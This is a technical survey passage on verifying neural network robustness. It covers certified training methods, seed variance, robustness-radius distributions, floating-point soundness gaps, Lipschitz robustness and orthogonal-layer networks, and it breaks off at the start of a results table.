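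Interval propagation works better for this purpose than tighter methods, although its bounds are looser. One explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and so harder to minimise. The best recent methods combine intervals with attacks. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the attack loss. SABR applies interval propagation to a smaller box around an input found by an attack. The adversarial distillation method, from June 2026, keeps the interval loss but changes the attack part. It trains the network to give attacked inputs the same probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives the unaltered ones. In a common set-up, its certified accuracy was up to 5.40 percentage points higher than that of an alternative that copies the teacher's internal features.

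Kaulen and colleagues examined how reliable such comparisons are. Every method has settings that trade standard accuracy against certified accuracy, and papers usually report only one choice. The study searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks for which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling. The search ran 100 training trials from each of three random starts, all with the same network design. α,β-CROWN then verified the best candidates with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. The table compares some earlier published results on CIFAR-10 with networks from the new fronts. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy.

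| Method | 2/255, published | 2/255, retuned | 8/255, published | 8/255, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84%, 52.85% | 71.40%, 55.54% | 48.94%, 34.97% | 52.59%, 35.09% |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52%, 53.97% | 76.78%, 59.86% | 46.29%, 33.38% | 55.11%, 33.77% |
| SABR | 79.24%, 62.84% | 81.96%, 64.11% | 52.38%, 35.13% | 54.93%, 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11%, 63.24% | 79.95%, 63.99% | 53.35%, 35.44% | 55.29%, 34.49% |

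At 2/255, the newer methods SABR and MTL-IBP keep a clear lead. At 8/255, the four retuned networks have certified accuracies within 1.4 points of one another, and plain IBP, the oldest method, has the highest. Much of the apparent progress at this radius came from better settings. The guarantee also comes with much lower accuracy on unaltered images, 53% to 55% for these networks compared with nearly 95% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network from Salvatore and colleagues.

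Even these figures are probably too high. Researchers in this area commonly tune their settings on the test set, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to allow comparison. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments, tuning on a fifth of the training images instead. At 2/255, every front was worse than the one tuned on the test set, and at 8/255 almost all the results were worse. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overstated performance. Some of the gap could arise because holding back images for tuning may leave fewer for training.

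### Variation between training runs

Training begins from random weights, so two networks with the same design and data can differ. Le and Cao trained ten networks on MNIST and ten on the Mars images, changing only the random seed. They stopped each run at a fixed accuracy, then used α,β-CROWN to check the first 100 test images with a limit of five minutes per query.

On MNIST, the networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At ε = 0.007, the share of images proved robust averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For the Mars networks, the largest standard deviation in this share was 11.8 points, at ε = 0.0009. Le and Cao compared these figures with eleven papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The largest improvements in those papers ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points. Based on this comparison, Le and Cao called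 such results unconvincing.

That conclusion goes too far, because they gave their networks ordinary training, whereas the eleven papers they criticise, including those that introduced CROWN-IBP and SABR, are about training for robustness. When Kaulen and colleagues trained their methods with three seeds each, the standard deviation was at most 0.5 points. Three seeds are few, but 0.5 is far below 28.9. The large variation is still a serious warning for anyone who verifies an ordinarily trained network and expects the result to hold for another copy trained the same way.

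Le and Cao also tested whether a seed that gives good results on some images does so on others. They split the 100 images in half and correlated the networks' results on the two halves. The correlation was at least 0.966 on MNIST but fell to 0.311 on the Mars images. The small samples may explain much of this contrast. With 50 images, chance alone can move a rate of 62% by about 7 points, which is as large as the differences between most of the Mars networks.

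### The largest safe radius

Certified accuracy is measured at one ε, but each input has its own critical ε, the radius up to which its class stays the same. In the running example, the lowest value of yA in a ball of radius ε is 2(1 − ε), as long as both units stay active. This exceeds 1.2 for every ε below 0.4, so the critical ε of the input (1, 0) is 0.4. Interval propagation without splitting gives a lower bound of 2(1 − 2ε), so it can prove CR only for radii below 0.2.

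In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues propose reporting the whole distribution of these radii. They studied 12 ordinarily trained MNIST networks, using the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and leaving out any that a network misclassified. For each image, they searched a grid of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399. Each result narrowed the search, since a proof at one radius rules out all smaller critical values and a counterexample rules out all larger ones.

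Their results show that changing ε can reverse a comparison between two networks. At 0.012, a common choice in the literature, one network was robust on 100% of its correctly classified training images and the other on 93%. At 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%. A paper that tested only 0.012 would therefore have recommended the network that was less robust at 0.04.

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test found no significant departure from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. If the radii were log-normal in general, a modest sample of images would be enough to estimate certified accuracy at any ε. But failing to reject a distribution with about 100 images is weak evidence for it, and most of the adversarially trained MNIST networks did not fit. The critical ε also depends on the network as well as the image, since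 the rank correlation of the radii between pairs of networks averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images.

The method also needs the verifier to answer many queries exactly, which limits it to networks that are fairly easy to verify. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the verifier could not resolve any query for 30% of the test images. This rose to 62% when the network was adversarially trained with a strong attack. Bosman and colleagues judged such distributions too uncertain to analyse.

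In Le and Cao's MNIST experiment, the average share of robust images fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 54.3% at 0.007 and 22.3% at 0.008. Around the middle of this range, a network whose safe radii are all 0.001 larger than another's would score about 30 points higher. Small differences in radii can therefore produce a standard deviation of 28.9 points between seeds. The same networks would have looked much more alike if the experiment had reported median radii.

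### Stable but wrong

Critics object that proving a network's output stable does not prove it correct. A network that ignores its input and always answers "cat" satisfies CR for that class at every input and every ε, but it is right 10% of the time on a test set with ten equally common classes.

Requiring the true label, as certified accuracy does, answers part of this objection. But the specification applies the label of the central image to the whole ball, and a verifier can't check that the label is right throughout. If the label is wrong, or if ε is so large that the ball includes pictures of something else, a network can satisfy the property only by giving wrong answers. So when CR holds, the network is right throughout the ball provided that the label is. Certified accuracy also needs standard accuracy beside it, because a proof about one image gives no assurance about images outside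 its ball.

### Proofs about real numbers, programs with rounding

A more technical criticism is that proofs about real numbers leave out rounding, which can make a deployed program's result depend on the order of its operations. With 64-bit floating-point numbers, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because it can't represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. If it does the subtraction first, the answer is 1.

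*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity) turns this effect into an attack. It adds a unit to an MNIST network that sums fixed numbers of this kind, and the unit's output reveals how the computer is doing the arithmetic. Under certain conditions, the unit switches on a hidden mechanism that changes the network's answers. One such network classified 98.11% of test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another responded to the order of addition, which depends on the software and hardware. On the same graphics processor with the same software, it classified 0.11% of images correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

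They then ran eight well-known verifiers, in ten configurations, on the sabotaged networks, using 100 test images. A verifier that covered every possible deployment would have reported that none of the images was robust. All ten configurations missed the mechanism that responds to numerical precision. They tried three versions of the mechanism that responds to the order of addition. All ten configurations caught the easiest, four caught the next and none caught the hardest. The hardest version never switched on in the eight environments they tested, so the verifiers missed a behaviour that is possible but nobody had observed.

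Careful programming alone doesn't prevent this failure. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic, even when it rounds its bounds correctly, can miss a result that the deployed program produces by adding the same numbers in a different order. Verifying with exact arithmetic doesn't help either, because the deployed program still rounds.

These experiments require an attacker who controls the network's weights and knows something about the computer that will run it, so they don't show that proofs about honestly trained networks are often wrong. Jia and Rinard had reported a related problem in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), where they efficiently found inputs that contradicted the results of two verifiers. Someone who verifies a network they trained themselves is at less risk than someone who verifies a downloaded one, but in both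 cases the proof doesn't cover the program that will run.

Szász and colleagues describe conditions under which a verifier could solve the problem, though they don't offer one. If the deployed program always performs its operations in the same known order, interval propagation is sound for that program when it uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. Much of the parallel hardware that makes networks fast doesn't meet this condition, because the order can change from run to run. Fixed-point arithmetic is another option because its rounding error is bounded. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* pursues a remedy for a different family of certificates.

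One can also verify the program's source code directly, with tools made for ordinary software. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), by Manino and colleagues, reports results for eight such tools on 912 tasks. In its basic configuration, CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but it also reported 121 violations that did not exist. In its basic configuration, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but it ran out of time or memory on the other 750 tasks.

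## The case for bounding the change in output: standard and Lipschitz robustness

A network can satisfy classification robustness even if its scores change a lot, as long as the same class keeps the highest score. Standard robustness (SR) and Lipschitz robustness (LR) limit how much the output can change. Neither definition depends on classes, so both also apply to networks that output a distance, a steering command or any other number.

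Write |x − x₀| for the chosen distance between two inputs and ‖N(x) − N(x₀)‖ for a chosen distance between two outputs. A network N satisfies SR(ε, δ) at x₀ if, for every x with |x − x₀| ≤ ε,

‖N(x) − N(x₀)‖ ≤ δ.

It satisfies LR(ε, K) at x₀ if, for the same inputs,

‖N(x) − N(x₀)‖ ≤ K·|x − x₀|.

SR applies the same limit δ throughout the ball, so the output may change by δ even when the input is very close to the centre. LR limits the change to K times the distance from the centre. This limit is at most Kε within the ball, so LR(ε, K) implies SR(ε, Kε).

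In the running example, yA equals 2·x1 and yB is constant throughout the ball of radius 0.25 around (1, 0). If L∞ measures the output distance too, the output changes by 2·|x1 − 1|, which is at most 0.5, so SR holds with δ = 0.5. It fails with δ = 0.4 because yA rises from 2 to 2.5 at (1.25, 0). LR holds with K = 2, since |x1 − 1| never exceeds the L∞ distance from the centre. It fails with K = 1.9, for example at (1.1, 0), where the output changes by 0.2 and the limit is 0.19. Shrinking the ball to a radius of 0.2 would make SR hold with δ = 0.4, but LR with K = 1.9 fails for every positive radius.

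### Comparing with the centre or comparing all pairs

Lipschitz continuity is stronger than LR at a point. A function N is Lipschitz continuous with constant K if ‖N(x) − N(x′)‖ ≤ K·|x − x′| for every pair of inputs x and x′. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey et al., 2019) uses this global version and calls the smallest such K the Lipschitz constant. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) restricts both inputs to a region, such as an ε-ball, which gives the region's local Lipschitz constant. LR, by contrast, compares each input only with x₀, so two other inputs in the ball may be very close together and still have very different outputs.

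Wurm gives an extreme example, the function that equals x when x is rational and 0 when x is irrational. Its value at 0 is 0, and its value at x is never further from 0 than x is, so it satisfies LR at 0 with K = 1 for every ε. But near 0.2, a rational and an irrational input can be arbitrarily close together while their outputs differ by about 0.2. The same happens near every other non-zero input, so no K works for all pairs in any ball around 0.

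A ReLU network is continuous, so it can't compute this function, but it can have a milder version of the same problem. The function 10·ReLU(x − 0.9) satisfies LR(1, 1) at 0, since its output stays at 0 until x = 0.9 and only reaches 1 at x = 1. Its slope between those two inputs is 10, so its local Lipschitz constant on the same ball is 10.

The difference disappears if LR holds at every input, which Wurm notes is equivalent to global Lipschitz continuity with the same K, whatever ε is. The equivalence holds because the straight line between two distant inputs can be divided into steps no longer than ε. Each step changes the output by at most K times the step's length, so the total change is at most K times the distance between the inputs.

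### Unclear images, class boundaries and control

In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio and colleagues support SR and LR with a hypothetical image of an unclear digit, which the network classifies as a 7 with 51% confidence. If a little noise raises this confidence to 91%, CR still holds, although the output has changed drastically. If the noise instead lowers it to 49%, 9 becomes the predicted class and CR fails, although the output has hardly changed. SR, applied to the confidences with a suitable δ, fails in the first case and holds in the second. On a clear image, CR and SR agree. If the confidence starts at 85%, both hold when it falls to 83%, and both fail when it falls to 45% and the class changes.

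Whether the jump to 91% is a fault depends on how people use the network. It does no harm if they act only on the class and 7 is right, but it matters if something else depends on the confidence, such as a rule that sends doubtful cases to a person. The same ambiguity arises in the running example, where SR with δ = 0.4 fails at (1.25, 0) because the network's confidence in class A rises from 0.69 to 0.79.

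SR and LR also remain reasonable requirements near a class boundary. In the running example, the scores at (0.61, 0) are 1.22 for A and 1.2 for B, so CR fails there for any ε of 0.01 or more. LR with K = 2 holds there and at every other input. A CR specification is even contradictory if two data points with different labels are within 2ε of each other, because their balls overlap and an input in both would need two classes at once. Casadio and colleagues accept that data points usually lie away from the boundaries, so this is more a problem for unusual datasets than a general defect of CR.

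The case for bounding the change in output is stronger in control, because a controller often has no classes to preserve. A network that steers a machine reads the machine's state, issues a command and then reads the new state. Suppose the network magnifies any difference in its input by at most K, and the machine magnifies any difference in the command by at most G. If K·G is less than 1, a disturbance shrinks each time it goes round the loop. Fazlyab and colleagues cite the use of K to bound a controller's gain as a reason to estimate K tightly.

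This "small-gain" test needs only one number from the network, so it works even for very deep ones. But Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, note that it can be very conservative, because it discards most information about how the network and the machine interact. Their method keeps more of this information, and the size of its final stability test depends on the widths of the network's last two layers but not on its depth. They compare pairs of trajectories instead of checking whether the machine returns to a fixed state, because the constants that a network adds in its layers can move that state or remove it. This kind of argument needs a Lipschitz bound over all pairs of inputs, so LR at chosen data points isn't enough.

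Jordan and Dimakis mention fairness as another use. If the input distance measures how much two people differ in the relevant respects, a small K means that similar people get similar outputs.

### Finding the constant of an existing network

Szegedy and colleagues used the upper bound on K that is easiest to compute, the product of the layers' magnification bounds, or norms. For the L∞ distance, a layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. In the running example, the first layer's rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so its norm is 2. The second layer's rows are (1, 1) for yA and (0, 0) for yB, so its norm is also 2. The product is 4, twice the true constant of 2.

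The product is too high because it combines two worst cases that can't happen together. The hidden unit h1 changes most when x1 and x2 move in the same direction, and h2 changes most when they move in opposite directions. With L2 distance, however, each layer's norm is √2, and the product is exactly the true constant, 2. In deep networks the errors multiply, so if each of ten layers contributes an unnecessary factor of 2, the bound is 1,024 times too high. Brau and colleagues say that the product is typically far too high for networks trained in the ordinary way. That makes it a poor basis for robustness guarantees, which divide an input's margin by K to get a safe radius.

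No known method is both fast and accurate on every network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that approximating the Lipschitz constant K to within any fixed factor is NP-hard for ReLU networks with three layers. Jordan and Dimakis had derived a similar result by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that no algorithm solves the logic problem 3-SAT in less than exponential time. The newer result doesn't need that assumption.

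LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, gives tighter bounds than the product by using limits on how much an activation function's output can change. If a ReLU's input changes by a, its output changes by some b between 0 and a, so b(a − b) ≥ 0. LipSDP multiplies each such inequality by a non-negative weight and adds them up, choosing the weights so that the sum implies a bound K on how much the whole network magnifies an L2 change. Finding the smallest such K is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over matrices that standard solvers can handle.

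LipSDP-Neuron has one weight for each hidden unit, while LipSDP-Layer has one for each layer, so it takes less compute but gives a looser bound. Of the three versions, only LipSDP-Network is unsound, because it adds inequalities that link pairs of units. These inequalities require the outputs of two ReLUs to change by the same amount whenever their inputs do, which is false if one is active and the other isn't. For example, LipSDP-Network certifies any K above 0 for the function ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), but this function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from −1 to 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

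The time needed to solve the semidefinite program grows quickly with the size of the network. LipSDP-Neuron took about 5 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 500 units and about 12 minutes for one with 3,000. The largest network that Fazlyab and colleagues tested had 50,000 hidden units in 500 layers and also took about 12 minutes. But they split it into blocks of five layers and multiplied the blocks' Lipschitz constants, which brings back some of the looseness of the simple product.

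Later work has made the method faster. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, replace the large matrix condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones, so they lose no accuracy. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that methods based on LipSDP still generally scale much less well than the product of norms. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) reports a method that scales better than LipSDP-Neuron and gives bounds at least as good. The tests used randomly generated networks with five inputs and two outputs, so they don't show how the method would perform on image classifiers.

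Fazlyab and colleagues thought their bounds on the Lipschitz constant were nearly exact because they were close to a "naive lower bound", the constant that the network would have without its activation functions. This isn't a valid lower bound for ReLU networks. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but removing the ReLUs gives x − (−x) = 2x, whose constant is 2.

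Jordan and Dimakis compute the exact constant instead. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so its local constant is the steepest slope of any piece in the region. Their program, LipMIP, represents each hidden unit by a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not, and a mixed-integer solver searches for the combination with the steepest slope. They used the exact values to measure the errors of other methods, some of which appear in the table. The first network in the table distinguishes ones from sevens in MNIST and has 60 hidden units, and its constants are for L∞ balls of size 0.1. The second has ten inputs and 70 hidden units, and its constants are for a cube with side length 1.

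| Method | Result | Time, MNIST | Error, MNIST | Error, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | Upper bound | Under 0.001 s | +213% | +997% |
| FastLip | Upper bound | 0.002 s | +63% | +388% |
| LipLP | Upper bound | 0.23 s | +39% | +362% |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | 20.6 s | +114% | +39% |
| CLEVER | Estimate | 20.6 s | −37% | +28% |
| LipMIP | Exact | 69.2 s | 0% | 0% |

FastLip bounds the slopes layer by layer, and LipLP is LipMIP with its binary variables allowed to take any value between 0 and 1. CLEVER estimates the Lipschitz constant from slopes at sampled inputs. Its estimate for MNIST is too low, so a robustness guarantee based on it could be false. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LipSDP, which bounds the L2 constant over all inputs rather than over a small region.

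LipMIP is too slow for large image classifiers. It also uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) reports that this makes LipMIP's results inaccurate in some cases. The paper's alternative rounds every bound outwards so that the computed range always contains the true value, but it doesn't scale either. The paper divides existing methods into scalable ones and validated ones, and lists none as both.

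Bound propagation narrows this gap but doesn't remove the rounding problem. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, first bound the input of every hidden unit over the ball. A unit has slope 1 if it stays active and 0 if it stays inactive. The method uses linear bounds for units that might switch, then works backwards from the output to bound the slope of the whole network. In the running example, both hidden units stay active in the ball, so yA has slope 2 in x1 and 0 in x2, and the bound is exactly 2. When some units might switch, branch and bound can tighten the result but takes more time. On tiny networks the bounds were comparable to exact values, and the method also handled convolutional image networks that were too large for earlier local methods.

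### Choosing K and checking it

Even if a tool can compute K exactly, someone has to decide which values are acceptable. Casadio and colleagues consider LR the most desirable of the four properties but also the hardest to interpret. They ask what it would mean for the class probabilities to change by no more than twice the distance between two images. One can picture a change to an image and a change in the probabilities, but there is no natural scale for comparing them.

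The value of K also depends on the scale of the scores, which may be arbitrary, and on the choice of input distance. Multiplying all the scores in the running example by ten makes no difference to CR, but it raises the smallest valid K from 2 to 20 and the smallest valid δ from 0.5 to 5. If K is valid for the L2 distance between inputs, the constant guaranteed for the L∞ distance is only K√n, where n is the number of input dimensions. For MNIST, √n is 28.

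The experiments in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* use ε = 0.1, with δ = 10 for SR and K = 10 for LR. Although δ and K are equal, LR allows the output to change by at most Kε = 1, a tenth of what SR allows. This stricter limit should temper the finding that none of the tested networks satisfied LR for any image. Choosing δ and K is easier in control, because inputs and outputs have physical units and an engineer can say how strongly a command should react to a change in speed or position.

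LR is also difficult to check. For L∞, a counterexample is an input at which some output changes by more than K times the change in every input coordinate. These conditions are linear, but they relate outputs to inputs, and many tools only accept conditions that constrain inputs and outputs separately. At the centre of the ball, x₀, both sides of the inequality are 0, so a solver that can't express strict inequalities will return x₀ as a false counterexample. Very close to x₀, both sides are so small that rounding errors may determine the result.

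### The gliding drone

Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, encountered these limits on a very small network. They simulated a centimetre-scale drone modelled on the gliding seed of the Javan cucumber, which steers by shifting its centre of mass. The network controls the drone and is meant to keep it close to a straight downward line. It has six inputs describing the drone's motion, angle and position; hidden layers of 6, 4 and 1 ReLU units; and one output, the position of the centre of mass. They trained it to imitate a conventional controller, using 24 commands from each of nine simulated flights.

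They trained one network in the ordinary way and another for LR. To train the second, they used an attack to search for the worst input near each training point, and included the largest K found at these inputs in the training loss. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025), a companion study, also trains for LR, using a larger controller with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units.

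Kessler and colleagues then wanted to verify LR with the solver Marabou, which they used through Vehicle. Marabou couldn't compare the outputs for two inputs, so they built a network containing two copies of the controller. They still couldn't include the input distance in the condition, so they replaced LR with a weaker property, SR with δ = K/ε, which limits the change in output to K/ε throughout the ball.

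The natural substitute would have been δ = Kε, the largest change in output that LR allows at the edge of the ball. With δ = K/ε, a smaller ball permits a larger change. For K = 0.00001 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.01, a million times what LR would allow. A counterexample to the new property also refutes LR, but proving the new property does very little to establish LR.

They tested 16 combinations of K and ε at the training points. In ten of them, the limit is 1 or more and both networks passed at every point. If the output runs from 0 to 1, as the rescaled inputs do, a limit of 1 rules out almost nothing. The table shows the other six.

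| ε | K | Limit K/ε | Passed, ordinary training | Passed, trained for LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 96.1% | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 | Timed out | 92.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 17.0% | 23.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | Timed out | 13.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | Timed out | 0% |

Training for LR helped a little wherever both networks have a result. But the first two figures for the ordinary network can't both be right for the same set of points. The limit is 0.1 in both rows, and the smaller ball lies inside the larger one, so any point that passes in the larger ball must also pass in the smaller one. Perhaps the solver finished different points in the two runs. The published code also appears to compare the network's output with the output recorded in the training data rather than with the network's own output at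 the centre. If so, some of the failures may reflect a poor fit to the data rather than a lack of robustness.

Kessler and colleagues also checked four requirements that don't refer to data points. One is that the drone must pitch down whenever it is more than a certain distance above the line. The ordinary network satisfied this only for distances of at least 46, and the network trained for LR only for distances of at least 30. For the matching requirement below the line, the threshold was 42 for both networks. Kessler and colleagues consider such wide regions useless in practice. Both networks failed one of the other two requirements and satisfied the other at every distance tested.

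The benefit was clearest when they analysed the controller and the drone together using CORA, a tool that computes every position the drone might reach. With it, they showed that the network trained for LR would bring the drone within a distance of 2 from the line after 20 seconds, from any starting height between 1.43 and 4.29, with all other starting values fixed. They could not show this for the ordinary network. Some of these computations took more than eight hours. Kessler and colleagues caution that part of the difference may come from how well each network had learned to steer, since they did not match the two for accuracy.

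## Networks built with a known Lipschitz constant

Finding K for a finished network is slow or gives a loose bound. Many researchers therefore constrain the network during training, so that they know a small K from the start. Certifying an input then takes one run of the network and one division. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds this way, while an older method they ran for comparison took about 42 minutes.

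### From a margin to a safe radius

Suppose that moving the input by any distance r moves the score vector by at most Kr, with both distances measured in the same Lp norm (p = 1, 2 or ∞). If such a move lowers the winning score by a and raises a rival's score by b, the margin between them shrinks by a + b.

For L∞, a and b can each be as large as Kr, so the margin shrinks by at most 2Kr. For L2, a² + b² can't exceed (Kr)². The sum a + b is then largest when a and b are equal, which gives √2·Kr. For L1, a + b itself can't exceed Kr. Hölder's inequality covers all these cases with the single bound 2^(1/q)·Kr, where q is the conjugate of p, meaning that 1/p + 1/q = 1. The class therefore can't change at any distance below

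margin / (K · 2^(1/q)).

The divisor is K for L1, K√2 for L2 and 2K for L∞.

In the running example, the margin at (1, 0) is 0.8. The product of the layers' norms gives K = 4 for L∞, so the certified radius is 0.8 / (2 × 4) = 0.1. The true constant, K = 2, gives a radius of 0.2. The nearest class boundary is 0.4 away, so both radii are correct and CR holds for ε = 0.25, but neither radius is large enough to prove it.

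The factor of 2 allows for B's score rising as fast as A's falls, but B's score is constant. A certifier can get a larger radius by directly bounding the Lipschitz constant of the margin, yA − yB. Here the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of L∞ distance, so the certified radius is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4. This radius is exact because the margin falls at its maximum rate from (1, 0) to the boundary at (0.6, 0). Where the margin falls more slowly, even the smallest valid constant gives a radius smaller than the true one.

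For larger networks, the margin's Lipschitz constant also has to come from a bound. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) subtracts one class's row of last-layer weights from the other's, then multiplies the norm of this difference by the norms of all the earlier layers. In the running example, the L∞ version of this bound is 2 × 2 = 4, which certifies a radius of only 0.2. In L2, both norms are √2, so the bound is 2 and certifies the full 0.4.

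The L2 product is exact because the first layer's matrix, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), lengthens every vector by the same factor, √2. This includes vectors in the direction the next layer stretches most, so multiplying the layers' largest stretch factors does not overestimate the combined stretch. Dividing this matrix by √2 makes it orthogonal, and orthogonal matrices are the main building block of networks with a known K.

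### Keeping the layers orthogonal

A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by W preserves the L2 length of every vector, so a layer that does only this has Lipschitz constant K = 1, as does any chain of such layers. An ordinary training step does not keep W orthogonal. Researchers maintain orthogonality with a penalty, a formula that only produces orthogonal matrices, or a different optimiser.

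Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, add a penalty proportional to the squared size of WᵀW − I. Minimising it fully after every training step would take too long, so they take a single corrective step:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The step changes each of W's singular values, the factors by which W stretches its principal directions, from s to (1 + β)s − βs³. With β = 0.5, 0.8 becomes 0.944, and a second step would make it 0.995. Brau and colleagues point out that repeating the step with β = 0.5 is a standard algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal, and that it converges if the singular values start between 0 and 1. But one step only brings the matrix closer to orthogonal, so K is only approximately 1, and a certificate would need a bound on each layer's actual norm after training.

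A reparameterised layer removes this approximation. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, train an unconstrained matrix V, which has fewer columns than rows, and compute the layer's weights from it:

W = I − 2P, where P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

P projects vectors onto the space that V's columns span. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so P² = P. P is also symmetric, so W = I − 2P satisfies WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P² = I. W is a reflection. If V is the single column (1, 2), the rows of W are (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). If training changes V to (1, 3), they become (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8). In both cases, the rows have length 1 and are perpendicular.

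Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position. Making that grid orthogonal doesn't make the convolution orthogonal, so Lai and colleagues apply a Fourier transform, which turns the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency. They use the formula above at each frequency and transform the result back. They found that LOT, one of several earlier constructions that rely on iteration or a truncated series, could lose orthogonality during training. Their formula needs no such approximation, but one layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix. In their tests, deep networks built from these layers did about as well as the alternatives or better.

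With either formula or penalty, the optimiser itself is ordinary. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, change the optimiser so that it multiplies W by a rotation instead of adding a correction to it. They turn the gradient into a matrix A whose transpose is −A. For any such A, the matrix exponential

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

is orthogonal, and so is W·exp(A). In two dimensions, if A has rows (0, −t) and (t, 0), exp(A) is a rotation by the angle t. Computing the exponential exactly at every step would be slow, but training steps in large networks are small, so a few terms usually suffice. The optimiser keeps terms up to A² for the smallest steps and up to A⁴ for larger ones, and computes the full exponential only when A's norm reaches 1. The small errors accumulate, so after each pass through the training data it replaces every W with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

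This optimiser works on matrices but not on convolutions, so Hu and colleagues leave convolutions out. They prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps round at the image's edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. These operations take little enough computation to be used in networks with up to two billion parameters.

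### Training for large margins

The certified radius depends on the margin relative to K, so a small K alone does not make a network robust. Dividing all the scores of an ordinary network by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with K = 1, but it shrinks the margins by the same factor and leaves every certified radius unchanged. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but an L2 change of about 0.07 is enough to reduce that margin to zero. The other network, with K = 1, has a certified radius of about 0.24.

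Leino and colleagues train for this ratio by giving the network an extra class, ⊥, which means "abstain". Let Kᵢ be a bound on how fast the score of class i can change, and let j be the class with the highest ordinary score. The score of ⊥ is the largest value, over all other classes i, of

yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε.

The score of ⊥ is a rival's score plus the most that the rival could gain and the winning class j could lose within ε. If class j scores higher than ⊥, no input within ε gets a different class. In the running example with L∞, the exact Lipschitz constants are 2 for A and 0 for B. For ε = 0.25, ⊥ scores 1.2 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.7, which is less than A's score of 2, so the network returns A with a certificate. If the product bound of 4 replaces A's exact constant, ⊥ scores 2.2 and the network abstains.

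Leino and colleagues call such a network a GloRo Net, short for "globally robust". It can use a standard training loss, because ⊥ is never the correct label. An abstention counts as an error, so training favours large margins and discourages steepness that doesn't help accuracy. Their CIFAR-10 network had a computed bound of 15.8 on K, and they showed the true constant was at least 11.0. For an ordinarily trained network, the computed bound was around ten million.

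Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a low K cannot realistically have large margins on every image, because a low K limits how complicated a function it can learn. Enlarging one image's margin may therefore use capacity that other images need. Their loss subtracts a fixed offset from the true class's score, so the true class must outscore the others by more than the offset for the loss to be low. If p is the resulting confidence in the true class, the loss is proportional to −(1 − p)^β · log p. The factor (1 − p)^β shrinks toward 0 as p approaches 1, so images that already have large margins have little effect on training. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, this loss raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.284.

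### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives results for an L2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.141. BRONet is the network Lai and colleagues built from their reflection layers. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Artificial images | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
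|---|---|---|---|---|---|
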